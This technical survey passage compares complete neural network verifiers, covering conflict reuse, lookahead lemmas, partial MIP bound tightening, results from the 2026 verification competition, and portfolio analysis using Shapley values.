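*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) reuses conflicts from one property when verifying the next. A conflict remains valid if the new property concerns the same network and an input region inside the old one, because a region with no counterexample has none in any part of it. Marabou passes the stored conflicts to a SAT solver, a program that decides whether a set of true-or-false rules can all hold. The solver rejects combinations of phases that the conflicts rule out and fixes phases that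 follow from the others. The conflicts need no shortening, since each new property starts a new tree.

In one test, the verifier searched for the largest safe perturbation of each of 1,000 digit images by verifying the same image at many values of epsilon. Reusing conflicts from larger values reduced the mean time from 316 to 234 seconds and raised the number of completed searches from 160 to 185. In another test, the verifier cut the input region in half whenever it ran out of time. Inheriting conflicts reduced the mean time from 84 to 44 seconds, although they had an effect only 1.7 times per task on average, so a single early rejection can evidently save a lot of work. These gains require a series of related properties, however, so they can't explain why MIPplanet did well on properties it solved one at a time.

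Davis and Wu (2026), in *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification*, look for such rules before the search starts. For each phase of each unstable ReLU, they fix that phase, run one quick bounding pass, and record every other phase this forces. In the three-neuron network, fixing h3 as blocking means x ≤ 0, so h1 must block too. The verifier can then shorten the cut δ1 + δ3 ≥ 1 to δ3 ≥ 1 without computing new bounds. Fixing h1 as passing also forces h3 to pass, a link that BaBSR misses.

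Davis and Wu added these rules to a version of α,β-CROWN that already used BICCOS. The means below cover the true properties that each version solved.

| Network | Properties proved | Mean subproblems | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR, CNN-A-Adv | 91 → 92 | 2,447 → 1,583 | 5.1 → 4.3 s |
| CIFAR, CNN-A-Mix | 88 → 90 | 4,434 → 2,713 | 13.3 → 10.1 s |
| CIFAR, CNN-B-Adv | 95 → 97 | 9,096 → 2,652 | 17.9 → 16.1 s |
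| TinyImageNet | 131 → 135 | 1,684 → 1,763 | 31.0 → 30.0 s |

On CNN-B-Adv, the search examined 71% fewer subproblems but took only 10% less time. A GPU processes subproblems in large batches, so removing some of them saves little time.

Marabou, which runs on CPUs, gained more. On the aircraft networks it proved 124 properties instead of 99, and the mean number of subproblems fell from 1,724 to 795. But the rules help only with proofs. On SafeNLP, a set of language-processing networks, Marabou proved 24 more properties but found 21 fewer counterexamples. Davis and Wu attribute the loss to chance changes in the search order.

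The experiments measure how often each part of the method succeeded, but not how the verifier performs without that part. In Marabou, more than 90% of attempts to shorten a conflict succeeded, while the logical check rejected only about 1% of the subproblems it examined. These rates don't establish which part is more useful, because a single rejection near the top of the tree can remove thousands of subproblems below it.

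## Hard instances: GPU branch-and-bound against full and partial MIP

Even with cuts and better branching rules, GPU verifiers leave a large share of properties undecided on some quite small networks. Liao and colleagues took six such networks from Wang and colleagues' experiments and tested whether a MIP solver could decide the properties that α,β-CROWN could not. Five are fully connected digit classifiers named after their shape, so 5×100 has five hidden layers of 100 ReLUs each. The sixth, CNN-B-Adv, is a convolutional CIFAR-10 classifier with 16,634 ReLUs and about 2 million parameters. Their designers did not train any of the six to be easy to verify.

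Each test covers 100 images at one perturbation size per network. An image is undecided if the verifier cannot prove it robust and α,β-CROWN finds no counterexample. Some undecided images may therefore have undiscovered counterexamples.

### Two hundred times longer for a few more images

Raising the time limit from 10 seconds to 2,000 let α,β-CROWN prove robustness for only 2 to 8 more images on each network. The earlier running-time model predicts roughly this, because 200 times as many subproblems add fewer than eight levels to a binary tree. Almost all the extra time went to images that stayed undecided. On 5×100, the mean time was 1,026 seconds per image, and the 50 undecided images account for 1,000 of those seconds.

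MN-BaB, another branch-and-bound verifier, adds multi-neuron constraints and left about as many images undecided as α,β-CROWN. After 2,000 seconds, the undecided share was 50% on 5×100, 55% on 6×500 and 24% on CNN-B-Adv, compared with 50%, 50% and 20% for α,β-CROWN.

### What training for verifiability changes

The seventh network in the study is the ResNet with 107,496 ReLUs on which α,β-CROWN decided every image. Its designers trained it with Wong's method, which adjusts the weights during training to improve a quickly computed bound on the worst-case output. Quick bounds are therefore tight on this network, and a verifier has little left to search. PRIMA, a verifier that relaxes small groups of neurons together, also decided every image in about 2 seconds, so the ease comes from the network rather than from α,β-CROWN.

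CNN-B-Adv classifies 78% of images correctly, while the ResNet classifies only 29% correctly. Part of that gap may reflect the ResNet's harder goal, since its properties allow each pixel to change by 8/255, compared with 2/255 for CNN-B-Adv. Liao and colleagues add that retraining is often impossible, for example when the person verifying a network has no access to its training data.

The benefit also seems to depend on the perturbation size. Verifying the robustly trained digit classifier that Tjeng and colleagues tested at ε = 0.1 rarely required branching, but the robustly trained classifier of the same size that Bunel and colleagues tested at ε = 0.14 to 0.175 had many hard properties.

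### Full MIP on the hard case

Liao and colleagues gave a full MIP encoding up to 10,000 seconds per image on the 5×100 network. It proved 40 of the 100 images robust, as many as α,β-CROWN did with a limit of 2,000 seconds. Its mean time was 6,100 seconds, about six times α,β-CROWN's, but most of that difference comes from the longer time limit. Attacks found no counterexample for 90 images, so full MIP left at least 50 undecided, and running those 50 to the limit adds 5,000 seconds to its mean.

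These results show no sign of MIPplanet's late lead over BaBSR. The two methods may have verified different images, in which case running both would help, but the totals don't show whether they did.

Of the other complete verifiers in the test, Marabou proved 28 images and nnenum, which follows the set of reachable values through the network and splits it when a ReLU can take either phase, proved 49. On CNN-B-Adv, nnenum did less well, leaving 40% of images undecided after 2,000 seconds, twice as many as α,β-CROWN.

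### A few 0-1 variables at a time

Partial MIP replaces one large problem per output with many small ones. It works through the network layer by layer:

1. Bound the first hidden layer by interval arithmetic, which is exact there.
2. For each neuron in the next layer, pick a few important unstable ReLUs from earlier layers and give them 0-1 variables. All other unstable ReLUs keep their triangle relaxation.
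3. Run Gurobi to find the neuron's lowest and highest possible input. These become its intermediate bounds.
4. Use the new bounds in the encodings for the following layer, and continue to the output.

Relaxing a 0-1 variable only adds solutions, so every bound remains valid. Partial MIP is incomplete, however, because the final bound may be too loose for a proof.

The three-neuron network from earlier sections shows why a few 0-1 variables can be enough. A 0-1 variable for h3 alone raises the lower bound on the output y from −0.25 to 0.25. Suppose y is the input of a ReLU in a larger network. With the relaxed bound of −0.25, that ReLU is unstable, so it needs a triangle relaxation, and the search may have to split it in thousands of subproblems. The search never has to split it with the bound of 0.25, because the ReLU is then always active.

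With K variables per neuron, Gurobi solves at most 2^K linear programs for each bound, far fewer than the worst case for a search over every unstable ReLU. In practice both searches do far better than their worst cases, so it takes an experiment to tell whether the saving is worth the lost precision. Liao and colleagues measured this tradeoff on one image, for the third hidden layer of the 5×100 network.

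| ReLUs with a 0-1 variable | Time | Mean gap between upper and lower bounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.6 s | 1.76 |
| 10 | 22.5 s | 1.37 |
| 20 | 42.1 s | 1.15 |
| 24 | 70.8 s | 1.08 |
| 29 | 373 s | 1.00 |
| All 116 | 3,300 s | 0.90 |

The first 24 variables give almost 80% of the possible improvement in about 2% of the time, but adding five more makes the calculation five times slower.

Partial MIP can give a tighter bound than full MIP when time is limited, because Gurobi may be far from solving the full problem when it has to stop. On a deeper layer of a digit classifier, partial MIP with six variables per neuron reached a mean gap of 2.80 in 21 seconds. Full MIP, starting from the same bounds for earlier layers, took 407 seconds to reach that gap.

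The idea predates this study. *Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding* (2022), which certifies global robustness, gives 0-1 variables only to neurons selected for refinement. An earlier version by Huang and colleagues chose ReLUs only from the layer directly before the neuron, ranking them by the size of the connecting weight times the gap between their bounds. That rule wastes 0-1 variables on ReLUs whose relaxation does no harm.

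### Choosing ReLUs from one linear program

Liao and colleagues' solution-aware score starts from a single linear program in which every ReLU is relaxed. To find an upper bound on a neuron's input, the solver maximises that input, and its solution gives an input and an output for every earlier ReLU. If a ReLU's output in the solution is higher than its true output for that input, the solution uses the slack in the triangle relaxation. If the two outputs are equal, making that ReLU exact would not change the solution.

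For a ReLU directly before the target, the score is this error times the ReLU's weight to the target. For a ReLU p one layer further back, the calculation must include the neurons between p and the target. Let e be the error at p, q a neuron that p feeds with weight c, and d the weight from q to the target.

1. Making p exact lowers its output by e, so the input of q changes by −ce.
2. If d is positive, the solver wants q's output to be high and has put it on the top side of its triangle. The output therefore changes by −rce, where r = u/(u − l) is that side's slope.
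3. If d is negative, the solver wants a low output and has put q on the ReLU itself. If q's input in the solution is s, the output changes from ReLU(s) to ReLU(s − ce).
4. Multiply the change in q's output by −d to get the predicted reduction in the target. If p feeds several neurons, add up their contributions.

The new score differs most from BaBSR's in the third step. BaBSR's score has no value for s. FSB's score differs from BaBSR's only in how it treats biases, so the two are the same on Liao and colleagues' small network from an earlier section, which has no biases. The table shows some cases in which p has an input between −1 and 1 and both ReLUs have a slope of 1/2.

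| c and d | Relaxed solution | BaBSR and FSB score | Solution-aware score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 1 | input of p is 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Both 1 | input of p is 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Both −1 | input of p is 0, input of q is 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Both −1 | input of p is 0, input of q is −0.2 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| Both −1 | input of p is 0, input of q is −0.8 | 0.25 | 0 |
| One 1, one −1 | any | 0 | 0 |

When p's input is 0, the top of the triangle is at 0.5, so e = 0.5. In the fourth row, making p exact raises q's input from −0.2 to 0.3 and its output from 0 to 0.3. In the fifth row, q's input rises only to −0.3, so q still outputs 0 and the target doesn't change.

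Liao and colleagues prove that making p exact never gains more than this score. Their argument takes the relaxed solution, sets p to its true output and passes the change forward as above. This gives a valid solution of the problem in which p is exact, and its target value is lower by exactly the score. The best solution of that problem can only be higher, so the real reduction can only be smaller. A score of zero therefore means that a ReLU does not need a 0-1 variable. (The argument assumes that q's new input stays within its intermediate bounds. Bounds from partial MIP can be tight enough to break this assumption, and the real gain could then exceed the score. The worst result would be a poor choice of ReLUs, since every bound is valid whichever ReLUs the method picks.)

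On one CNN-B-Adv image, 10 variables chosen by the solution-aware score tightened the fourth layer's bounds as much as 22 chosen by FSB's score. Four chosen by the solution-aware score did as well as 24 chosen by Huang and colleagues' rule. The solution-aware and FSB scores differed less in running time than in number of variables, because many of the ReLUs that FSB's score adds are irrelevant and Gurobi spends little time on them.

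### The order in which Gurobi branches

The solution-aware score worked well for selecting ReLUs but poorly for deciding which to split first. Liao and colleagues fixed the selection on the same CNN-B-Adv image and changed only the order in which Gurobi branched. With 45 variables, Gurobi took 252 seconds using its own order, 251 using a fixed order from FSB's score, and 448 using a fixed order from the solution-aware score. With 60 variables, the times were 306, 281 and 971 seconds, and the solution-aware order also gave a looser bound than FSB's.

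They explain that the solution-aware score describes a single relaxed solution. After a few splits, each branch has a different solution, and the old scores may be wrong for it. FSB's score uses only weights and bounds, so it depends less on where the search started.

In this test, a fixed order from a close relative of BaBSR's score was as fast as Gurobi's adaptive order, or slightly faster. This is some evidence against the suggestion that MIPplanet caught up with BaBSR because Gurobi adapts its choices during a long search while BaBSR's score becomes less useful. But the test used one image, and a better score had already removed most of the unimportant ReLUs. Ordering the 60 well-chosen variables that remained is much easier than picking from a thousand after thousands of splits.

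### Results of the hybrid

The full method, Hybrid MILP, first runs α,β-CROWN for 10 seconds, or 30 on the two largest hard networks, and then applies partial MIP to the images still undecided. The table gives the percentage of undecided images and the mean time per image. Refined β-CROWN is an older combination of MIP and branch-and-bound.

| Network | α,β-CROWN, 10 s | α,β-CROWN, 2,000 s | Refined β-CROWN | Hybrid MILP |
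|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5×100 | 57% (6.9 s) | 50% (1,026 s) | 13% (92 s) | 13% (46 s) |
| 5×200 | 50% (6.5 s) | 46% (930 s) | 9% (80 s) | 8% (71 s) |
| 8×100 | 63% (7.2 s) | 58% (1,163 s) | 21% (102 s) | 15% (61 s) |
| 8×200 | 56% (6.8 s) | 54% (1,083 s) | 16% (83 s) | 8% (78 s) |
| 6×500 | 53% (6.4 s) | 50% (1,002 s) | cannot run | 10% (402 s) |
| CNN-B-Adv | 28% (4.3 s) | 20% (373 s) | cannot run | 11% (417 s) |

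(For 8×100, Liao and colleagues also print a mean of 930 seconds at the longer limit. The 58 undecided images alone account for 1,160, so 1,163 must be the right figure.)

The hybrid leaves 8% to 15% of images undecided, against 20% to 58% for α,β-CROWN with the long limit. On the four smallest networks it is also more than ten times faster on average. A single image on 6×500 gives an idea of how much precision it gains. An attack succeeds at an ε of about 0.11, and partial MIP proved robustness up to 0.1054, which is almost the exact limit. In 10,000 seconds, α,β-CROWN got only as far as 0.0467. (The paper prints 1.054 for the first figure, which can't be right if a counterexample exists at 0.11.)

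The mean times understate how long a hard image takes, because α,β-CROWN decides many images within seconds. Excluding the time spent in α,β-CROWN, partial MIP takes about 70 seconds for each remaining image on 5×100 and about half an hour on CNN-B-Adv. On CNN-B-Adv, the hybrid is no faster than α,β-CROWN with the long time limit, but it decides nine more images.

With 100 images per network, one percentage point is one image. The hybrid's lead of 37 to 46 points over α,β-CROWN on the digit classifiers is far too large to be chance, but its one-point lead over refined β-CROWN on 5×200 is too small to be meaningful. Liao and colleagues chose networks because α,β-CROWN struggles on them, which creates the same kind of bias as sorting properties by one solver's time. Their results show that partial MIP can rescue a stalled search, but not how often searches stall.

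Liao and colleagues also set the number of 0-1 variables by hand. For the fully connected networks, they chose at least 48 ReLUs for each neuron in the second hidden layer, 21 in the third, 11 in the fourth, and so on down to 1 in the eighth, then 14 for each output. For CNN-B-Adv, they chose 200 for the second layer, none for the third, and between 45 and 300 for the outputs. They found these numbers by experiment. On the four smallest networks, they aimed for running times close to refined β-CROWN's. A new network would need its own settings, and results might be worse without tuning.

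The methods also used different hardware. Partial MIP ran 20 threads on a 32-core processor, while α,β-CROWN ran more than 4,096 threads on a GPU. Comparing thread counts makes the hybrid look more impressive than it is, because a GPU thread does much less than a processor core. Gurobi also could not have used the GPU for its search. The times show how fast each method runs on one powerful workstation.

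### Why tighter hidden-layer bounds matter

Refined β-CROWN most clearly shows where the improvement comes from. It uses full MIP to compute very tight bounds for hidden neurons, then runs the usual GPU branch-and-bound from those bounds. It can compute these bounds for almost every neuron in the two five-layer networks, but has time for only some in the eight-layer ones. It cannot handle networks with more than about 2,000 ReLUs.

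Better starting bounds cut the share of undecided images by 37 or 38 percentage points on all four networks and reduced the mean time by a factor of more than 11. Liao and colleagues quote similar results from the β-CROWN experiments, with 14% to 20% of 1,000 images per network left undecided. On the 5×100 network, MIP applied to the whole problem at once verified 40 images, while using MIP only to tighten the hidden-layer bounds and β-CROWN for the search verified 77.

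Bound propagation can also tighten hidden-layer bounds, but it uses single-neuron relaxations. Salman and colleagues proved a limit on how tight these relaxations can make the bounds in each layer, and any looseness carries over into the next. Giving a ReLU a 0-1 variable removes its relaxation while Gurobi computes a bound. Wang and colleagues also point out that optimising every hidden neuron's bounds separately would take too many slopes and multipliers, so β-CROWN shares them among the neurons of a layer. This saves memory and time but makes the bounds somewhat looser.

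Two smaller tests by Liao and colleagues support the same explanation. On 5×100, partial MIP in the second layer gave much tighter bounds in the third than linear programs did. On a CNN-B-Adv image, they computed all the hidden bounds with partial MIP, then compared methods on the output bound alone. Partial MIP still gave a better bound than full MIP at every reasonable time limit, so using few 0-1 variables helps in the last layer too.

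This casts some doubt on MIPplanet as a test of what MIP can do. On the two convolutional digit classifiers, MIPplanet started from quickly computed bounds, so it could not use MIP in the way that works best on these hard networks.

### Is there an alternative on hard networks?

Liao and colleagues' conclusion that nothing else currently competes with partial MIP on hard instances looks too strong for CNN-B-Adv. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, BICCOS left 10.5% of images undecided, about the same as the hybrid's 11%, and its mean time was 18 seconds, compared with 417 for the hybrid. The two image sets differ, so the undecided rates are only roughly comparable, but the difference in speed is too large for that to explain.

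Liao and colleagues did not run BICCOS, and they could not run GCP-CROWN because they had no access to CPLEX, the solver that generates its cuts. They instead inferred from published figures that the hybrid is much more accurate. This inference is probably right for the original GCP-CROWN, which proved only 2 percentage points more than β-CROWN on this network.

Partial MIP gained most on the fully connected digit classifiers, which Zhou and colleagues' comparison does not include. Running BICCOS on the 5×100 and 8×200 networks would show whether cuts can replace tight hidden-layer bounds or whether the two work best together. Liao and colleagues presented their work at ATVA 2025, a conference on automated verification, and no independent replication seems to have appeared.

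### Full MIP with better bounds

α-CROWN + MIP is a simpler combination that needs no selection of ReLUs. It computes intermediate bounds with α-CROWN on the GPU, then gives the full MIP encoding to Gurobi. *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* introduced it as a baseline and tested it on the CIFAR-10 networks Base, Wide and Deep, with 100 properties each and a one-hour limit. The table gives mean times and timeout rates.

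| Network | MIPplanet | α-CROWN + MIP | β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 2,850 s, 68% | 336 s, 3% | 118 s, 3% |
| Wide | 2,418 s, 46% | 204 s, 0% | 78 s, 2% |
| Deep | 2,302 s, 40% | 77 s, 0% | 5.7 s, 0% |

Both MIP columns use the same kind of exact encoding. The MIPplanet figures come from earlier experiments, so newer hardware and a newer version of Gurobi may explain part of the fall from 68% to 3%. They probably don't explain all of it, and the tighter bounds are a likely reason for much of the rest.

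On Wide, a version of the original crossover appears again, this time with a GPU verifier. Excluding its timeouts, β-CROWN took about 6 seconds per property, compared with 204 for α-CROWN + MIP, but it timed out on two properties, while α-CROWN + MIP solved them all. Two properties are very little evidence, but the paper also reports more generally that leading verifiers sometimes time out on hard properties that a MIP solver finishes fairly quickly, occasionally without branching. It attributes this to cuts, because α-CROWN + MIP explored far fewer branches than the GPU verifiers.

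Results on seven other networks, including CNN-B-Adv, are mixed. α-CROWN + MIP verified 2 to 2.5 percentage points more images than β-CROWN on three networks, but 1.5 to 19.5 points fewer on the other four, even with 600 seconds per image. Its mean time was below 80 seconds on the networks where it did better and above 120 seconds where it did worse. Full MIP evidently helps when Gurobi can finish most of its searches, but the advantage soon disappears when it can't.

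It did worst on CNN-B-Adv, where it proved 27% of images in a mean of 361 seconds, compared with 46.5% for β-CROWN. Liao and colleagues reprint this result under the name refined β-CROWN, a different method that they say cannot run on the network.

α,β-CROWN now uses both approaches. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes its developers' use of α-CROWN + MIP for smaller networks. For harder searches, they have added Clip-and-Verify, which tightens hidden-layer bounds during branch-and-bound and discards parts of a subproblem that cannot contain a counterexample. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) notes that MIP could also compute these bounds, one neuron at a time from the first layer onwards, but that each calculation is NP-hard in general. On one type of control problem, Clip-and-Verify reduced both problem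 size and total running time by more than half.

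## Competitions and independent benchmarks

The experiments so far mostly change one part of a verifier at a time. But users run a whole tool, which usually attacks the network first, then tries quick bounds, and searches only if both fail. Comparing whole tools shows how well these parts work together, often on networks that the tools' developers did not choose. However, the results also depend on hardware, tuning and programming, so a ranking rarely shows why one tool beat another.

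The largest such comparison is the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), held every year since 2020. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the latest results in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, which the organisers presented in Lisbon in July 2026. Eleven teams entered 13 tools. α,β-CROWN won the main track with 2,344 of 2,400 possible points, ahead of Vibecheck (2,279), PyRAT (1,814) and NeuralSAT (1,726). Its developers report in *Clip-and-Verify* that it also won every edition from 2021 to 2025. The 2025 edition was smaller, with eight teams, 16 regular benchmarks and 9 extended ones, and Kaulen and colleagues list NeuralSAT second and PyRAT third.

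Vibecheck was new in 2026. Two developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming agent. It combines bound propagation, GPU branch-and-bound and MIP solving. Other researchers had already published most of these methods. Vibecheck still came very close to a much older tool, which suggests that much of a verifier's rank now depends on how well it implements known methods.

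### Rules that affect the ranking

Each competition instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a benchmark is a set of related instances. Whoever proposes a benchmark sets its time limits, which normally total at most six hours per benchmark, or an average of 216 seconds per instance for a benchmark of 100. Across the 3,373 instances of the 2026 main track, the limit averaged 141 seconds.

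Each team picks one of three rented machines that cost about the same. One has 64 virtual processor cores and no GPU, one has 32 cores and a recent GPU, and one has 8 cores and an older GPU. In 2026, ten of the 13 tools ran on the machine with 32 cores, and the other three ran without a GPU and came 9th, 11th and 12th. Comparing tools at equal cost is sensible for a user with a fixed budget, but it does not separate the effect of the algorithm from that of the hardware.

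A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, an undecided instance earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150 points. The organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100. Tools get no extra points for finishing faster within the time limit.

The penalty decided third place in 2026. On safenlp, a benchmark of small language classifiers, NeuralSAT solved 963 of 1,080 instances but gave 86 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, so it scored zero. If those 86 had counted as undecided, it would have gained about 89 points and finished one point ahead of PyRAT.

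A tool loses points for a wrong proof only if another tool produces a valid counterexample. On a benchmark of vision transformers, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. The benchmark's designers had removed most properties with known counterexamples, and they warn that it may not expose unsound verifiers. ACT may have a better method for these networks, but it gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks, and the scoring could easily miss wrong proofs here.

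Competitions also differ from ordinary use in that developers can tune their settings for each benchmark. Many developers propose benchmarks too, and the α,β-CROWN team proposed or co-proposed seven of the 24 in the main track. It also came first or tied for first on nearly all the others, so proposing benchmarks doesn't explain its whole lead.

### Is the winner a branch-and-bound solver?

The ranking cannot show whether branch-and-bound beats MIP, because nobody entered a tool that relies on MIP alone and several of the strongest tools use both methods. α,β-CROWN uses α-CROWN + MIP on smaller networks, Vibecheck includes a MIP solver, and Bright, which came seventh, can use one for parts of its search. The published results do not record which component decided each instance.

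The sat_relu benchmark consists of 100 random 3-SAT puzzles with up to 100 variables, encoded as networks with one hidden layer, much as in Katz and colleagues' proof that verification is NP-complete. Half the puzzles have a solution, which appears as a counterexample. Four tools decided all 100 instances: α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, Bright and NeuralSAT, which learns conflicts from failed branches. Three of the four can call a MIP solver, but that may not explain their success, because CORA, which splits both inputs and neurons and needs no MIP solver, also proved all 50 true properties, although it gave one wrong answer on a false one.

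### Proofs separate the tools more than counterexamples

One entrant, SuperSimple, deliberately does no search. It runs a gradient attack, then bound propagation with fixed and then optimised slopes, and stops if neither decides the property. Its results roughly indicate how many instances need a search. SuperSimple decided 1,551 of the 3,373 instances, or 46%, while α,β-CROWN decided 94%.

SuperSimple trailed α,β-CROWN by much more on proofs than on counterexamples. It found 1,007 counterexamples against α,β-CROWN's 1,182, but only 544 proofs against 1,982. The safenlp benchmark accounts for 662 of those counterexamples. Without it, SuperSimple found two thirds as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only a quarter as many proofs.

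The table gives the results on eight benchmarks, with proofs before the plus sign and counterexamples after it.

| Benchmark | Instances | Mean limit | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT | SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft) | 186 | 116 s | 139 + 47 | 139 + 47 | 139 + 47 | 54 + 38 |
| safenlp | 1,080 | 20 s | 418 + 662 | 418 + 662 | 387 + 660 | 161 + 662 |
| sat_relu | 100 | 100 s | 50 + 50 | 50 + 50 | 39 + 50 | 31 + 34 |
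| cora | 180 | 30 s | 25 + 127 | 25 + 127 | 24 + 126 | 21 + 126 |
| relusplitter | 120 | 180 s | 96 + 24 | 96 + 24 | 70 + 24 | 28 + 24 |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 100 s | 127 + 33 | 125 + 33 | 88 + 31 | 0 + 33 |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 100 s | 139 + 38 | 139 + 39 | 75 + 35 | 0 + 35 |
| Certified training | 60 | 360 s | 27 + 11 | 22 + 11 | 6 + 10 | 0 + 11 |

(SuperSimple also gave 14 wrong answers on sat_relu, so its 31 proofs there may not be reliable.)

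On relusplitter, all four tools found all 24 counterexamples, but the number of proofs ranged from 28 to 96. The benchmark takes existing properties and rewrites some of the networks so that stable neurons become unstable, without changing what the network computes. One such rewrite uses the identity z = ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z) + 2. If z lies between 1 and 3, a ReLU with input z is always active, but both ReLUs in the identity are unstable. Under the triangle relaxation, the right-hand side can take any value from 1.5 to 2.5 at z = 2. The relaxation fails here for the same reason as on TwinStream. Even so, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved every instance.

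SoundnessBench contains counterexamples deliberately placed where gradient attacks tend to miss them. SuperSimple found none, PyRAT 7, Vibecheck 39 and α,β-CROWN 45. On most other benchmarks, a fast attack settles the false properties before any search begins. A comparison that mixes true and false properties may therefore favor tools with a good attack, and a general MIP solver does not run one. Results on true properties are a better basis for comparing the searches themselves.

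### Easy and hard instances within a benchmark

Scores don't measure speed, and a tool that proves fewer properties overall can still be faster on individual ones. On many true CIFAR-100 properties, PyRAT finished in 5 to 8 seconds, while α,β-CROWN took about 19. In total, α,β-CROWN proved 127 properties and PyRAT proved 88. The α,β-CROWN times barely vary between those properties, so most of the 19 seconds is probably spent in fixed stages of the program.

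ACAS Xu has a similar crossover. On the easiest properties, nnenum took 0.1 to 0.3 seconds on an ordinary processor, while PyRAT took about one second on its GPU machine. On one harder property, nnenum took 77.5 seconds and PyRAT took 1.9 seconds.

Neither crossover is between branch-and-bound and MIP. PyRAT and α,β-CROWN both use branch-and-bound on the GPU for large ReLU networks, yet one is faster on easy properties while the other solves more of the hard ones. An easy-hard pattern between two tools is therefore weak evidence of a difference between two families of methods. In the earlier cost model, set-up time is enough to produce this pattern if the tool that takes longer to start also searches better.

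Results for whole benchmarks are less informative. The two leading tools decided every instance on the small fully connected networks of ACAS Xu, safenlp and sat_relu. On the larger convolutional networks, α,β-CROWN left 20% of the CIFAR-100 instances and 12% of the TinyImageNet instances undecided. But the best tools also left 28 instances (16%) undecided on cora, whose networks are fully connected with seven layers of 250 ReLUs. Cora's proposers set a limit of about 30 seconds to encourage fast verification. Within that limit, SuperSimple solved 147 instances and the best tools solved 152, so search added only five.

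### Are the time limits too short?

Liao and colleagues object that the competition's short time limits favour easy instances. The results partly support this, since α,β-CROWN solved every instance in 13 of the 24 main-track benchmarks. Those benchmarks can no longer show which method is better on hard properties.

Longer time limits alone might change little for branch-and-bound, since α,β-CROWN gained little from them in Liao and colleagues' tests. Partial MIP would benefit much more, because it could hardly run within cora's 30-second limit, and cora's networks resemble those on which it gained most. Besides filling the benchmarks with easy instances, short limits can therefore exclude the method that would solve the hard ones.

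The six-hour cap is not the main obstacle. It allows 216 seconds per image on a benchmark of 100 images, which would probably be enough for partial MIP on Liao and colleagues' four smallest networks. Someone could propose that benchmark under the present rules. On CNN-B-Adv, partial MIP takes about half an hour per hard image, so the cap would allow only a dozen such images.

The certified training benchmark, new in 2026, partly addresses the objection. Its six networks come from recent methods for training provably robust classifiers. Its proposer ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 properties per network, for up to 1,000 seconds per property. The verifier timed out on 5% of the properties overall and on 14% for the worst network. He then chose 60 instances spread across the range of running times, including 18 on which the verifier had timed out.

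In the competition, α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60 properties, including every one that any tool proved. This result is not decisive, because the proposer selected the properties by α,β-CROWN's times, and it had already solved 42 of them during selection. Lu and Kumar's experiment had the same problem because it sorted by one solver's time. If the proposer had used Vibecheck's times instead, the gap between the two tools might have been smaller or even reversed.

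Even here, other tools sometimes did better than α,β-CROWN. In 4 seconds, Vibecheck found a counterexample that α,β-CROWN missed. On two true properties, NeuralSAT needed 14 seconds, α,β-CROWN about 69 and Vibecheck about 245, although NeuralSAT proved far fewer properties overall. No tool decided the remaining 21 instances.

### How much verifiers complement one another

It is hard to tell from a ranking whether a weaker tool solves any problems that the winner can't. In *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification*, König, Bosman and colleagues (2024) studied this question with 79 image classifiers, 41 trained on MNIST and 38 on CIFAR-10. They tested each network's robustness on 100 images, mainly at ε = 0.012. They ran five verifiers on a single CPU core each and three on a GPU, with a limit of one hour per property. They kept every tool's default settings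 to imitate an ordinary user.

They measured each tool's marginal contribution to a portfolio, meaning a set of tools that all try the same property. The marginal contribution is the number of properties the portfolio would no longer solve without that tool. This measure undervalues tools that duplicate each other. Suppose A and B solve the same ten properties, and C solves only two, which A and B miss. Removing either A or B loses nothing because the other remains, so each has a marginal contribution of 0, while C has 2.

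The Shapley value avoids this by averaging each tool's contribution over every order in which the tools could join the portfolio. A adds ten properties if it joins before B and none if it joins after, and the same is true of B relative to A, so each has a Shapley value of 5. C always adds two, so its value is 2. The values sum to 12, the number of properties the whole portfolio solves.

The table shows results for the five CPU-based tools on ReLU networks, with 2,500 properties per data set. "Unique share" is a tool's marginal contribution divided by the sum of all five tools' marginal contributions. "Shapley share" is the same ratio calculated with Shapley values.

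| Verifier | MNIST solved | Unique share | Shapley share | CIFAR solved | Unique share | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriNet | 1,799 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 841 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| nnenum | 1,754 | 0.17 | 0.31 | 76 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Marabou | 1,001 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 400 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Neurify | 871 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 915 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| BaBSB | 358 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 307 | 0.00 | 0.09 |

On MNIST, Neurify solved fewer than half as many properties as VeriNet but had the largest share of properties that no other tool solved. BaBSB, the input-splitting method from Bunel and colleagues' study, came last by a wide margin but solved some properties that every other tool missed.

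These shares can make the gain look larger than it is. As a portfolio, the five tools solved about 6% more properties than the best single tool on each data set. They solved 1,913 on MNIST, 114 more than VeriNet alone, and 972 on CIFAR, 57 more than Neurify alone. Choosing which tool to start with is the harder decision, since nnenum was nearly the best on MNIST and the worst on CIFAR.

The two data sets also tested different abilities, mainly proving robustness on MNIST and finding counterexamples on CIFAR. Of the properties that the processor-based tools solved, 91% on MNIST were true and 97% on CIFAR were false. Neurify led on CIFAR mostly by finding counterexamples, so its lead there is little evidence of how well it proves robustness.

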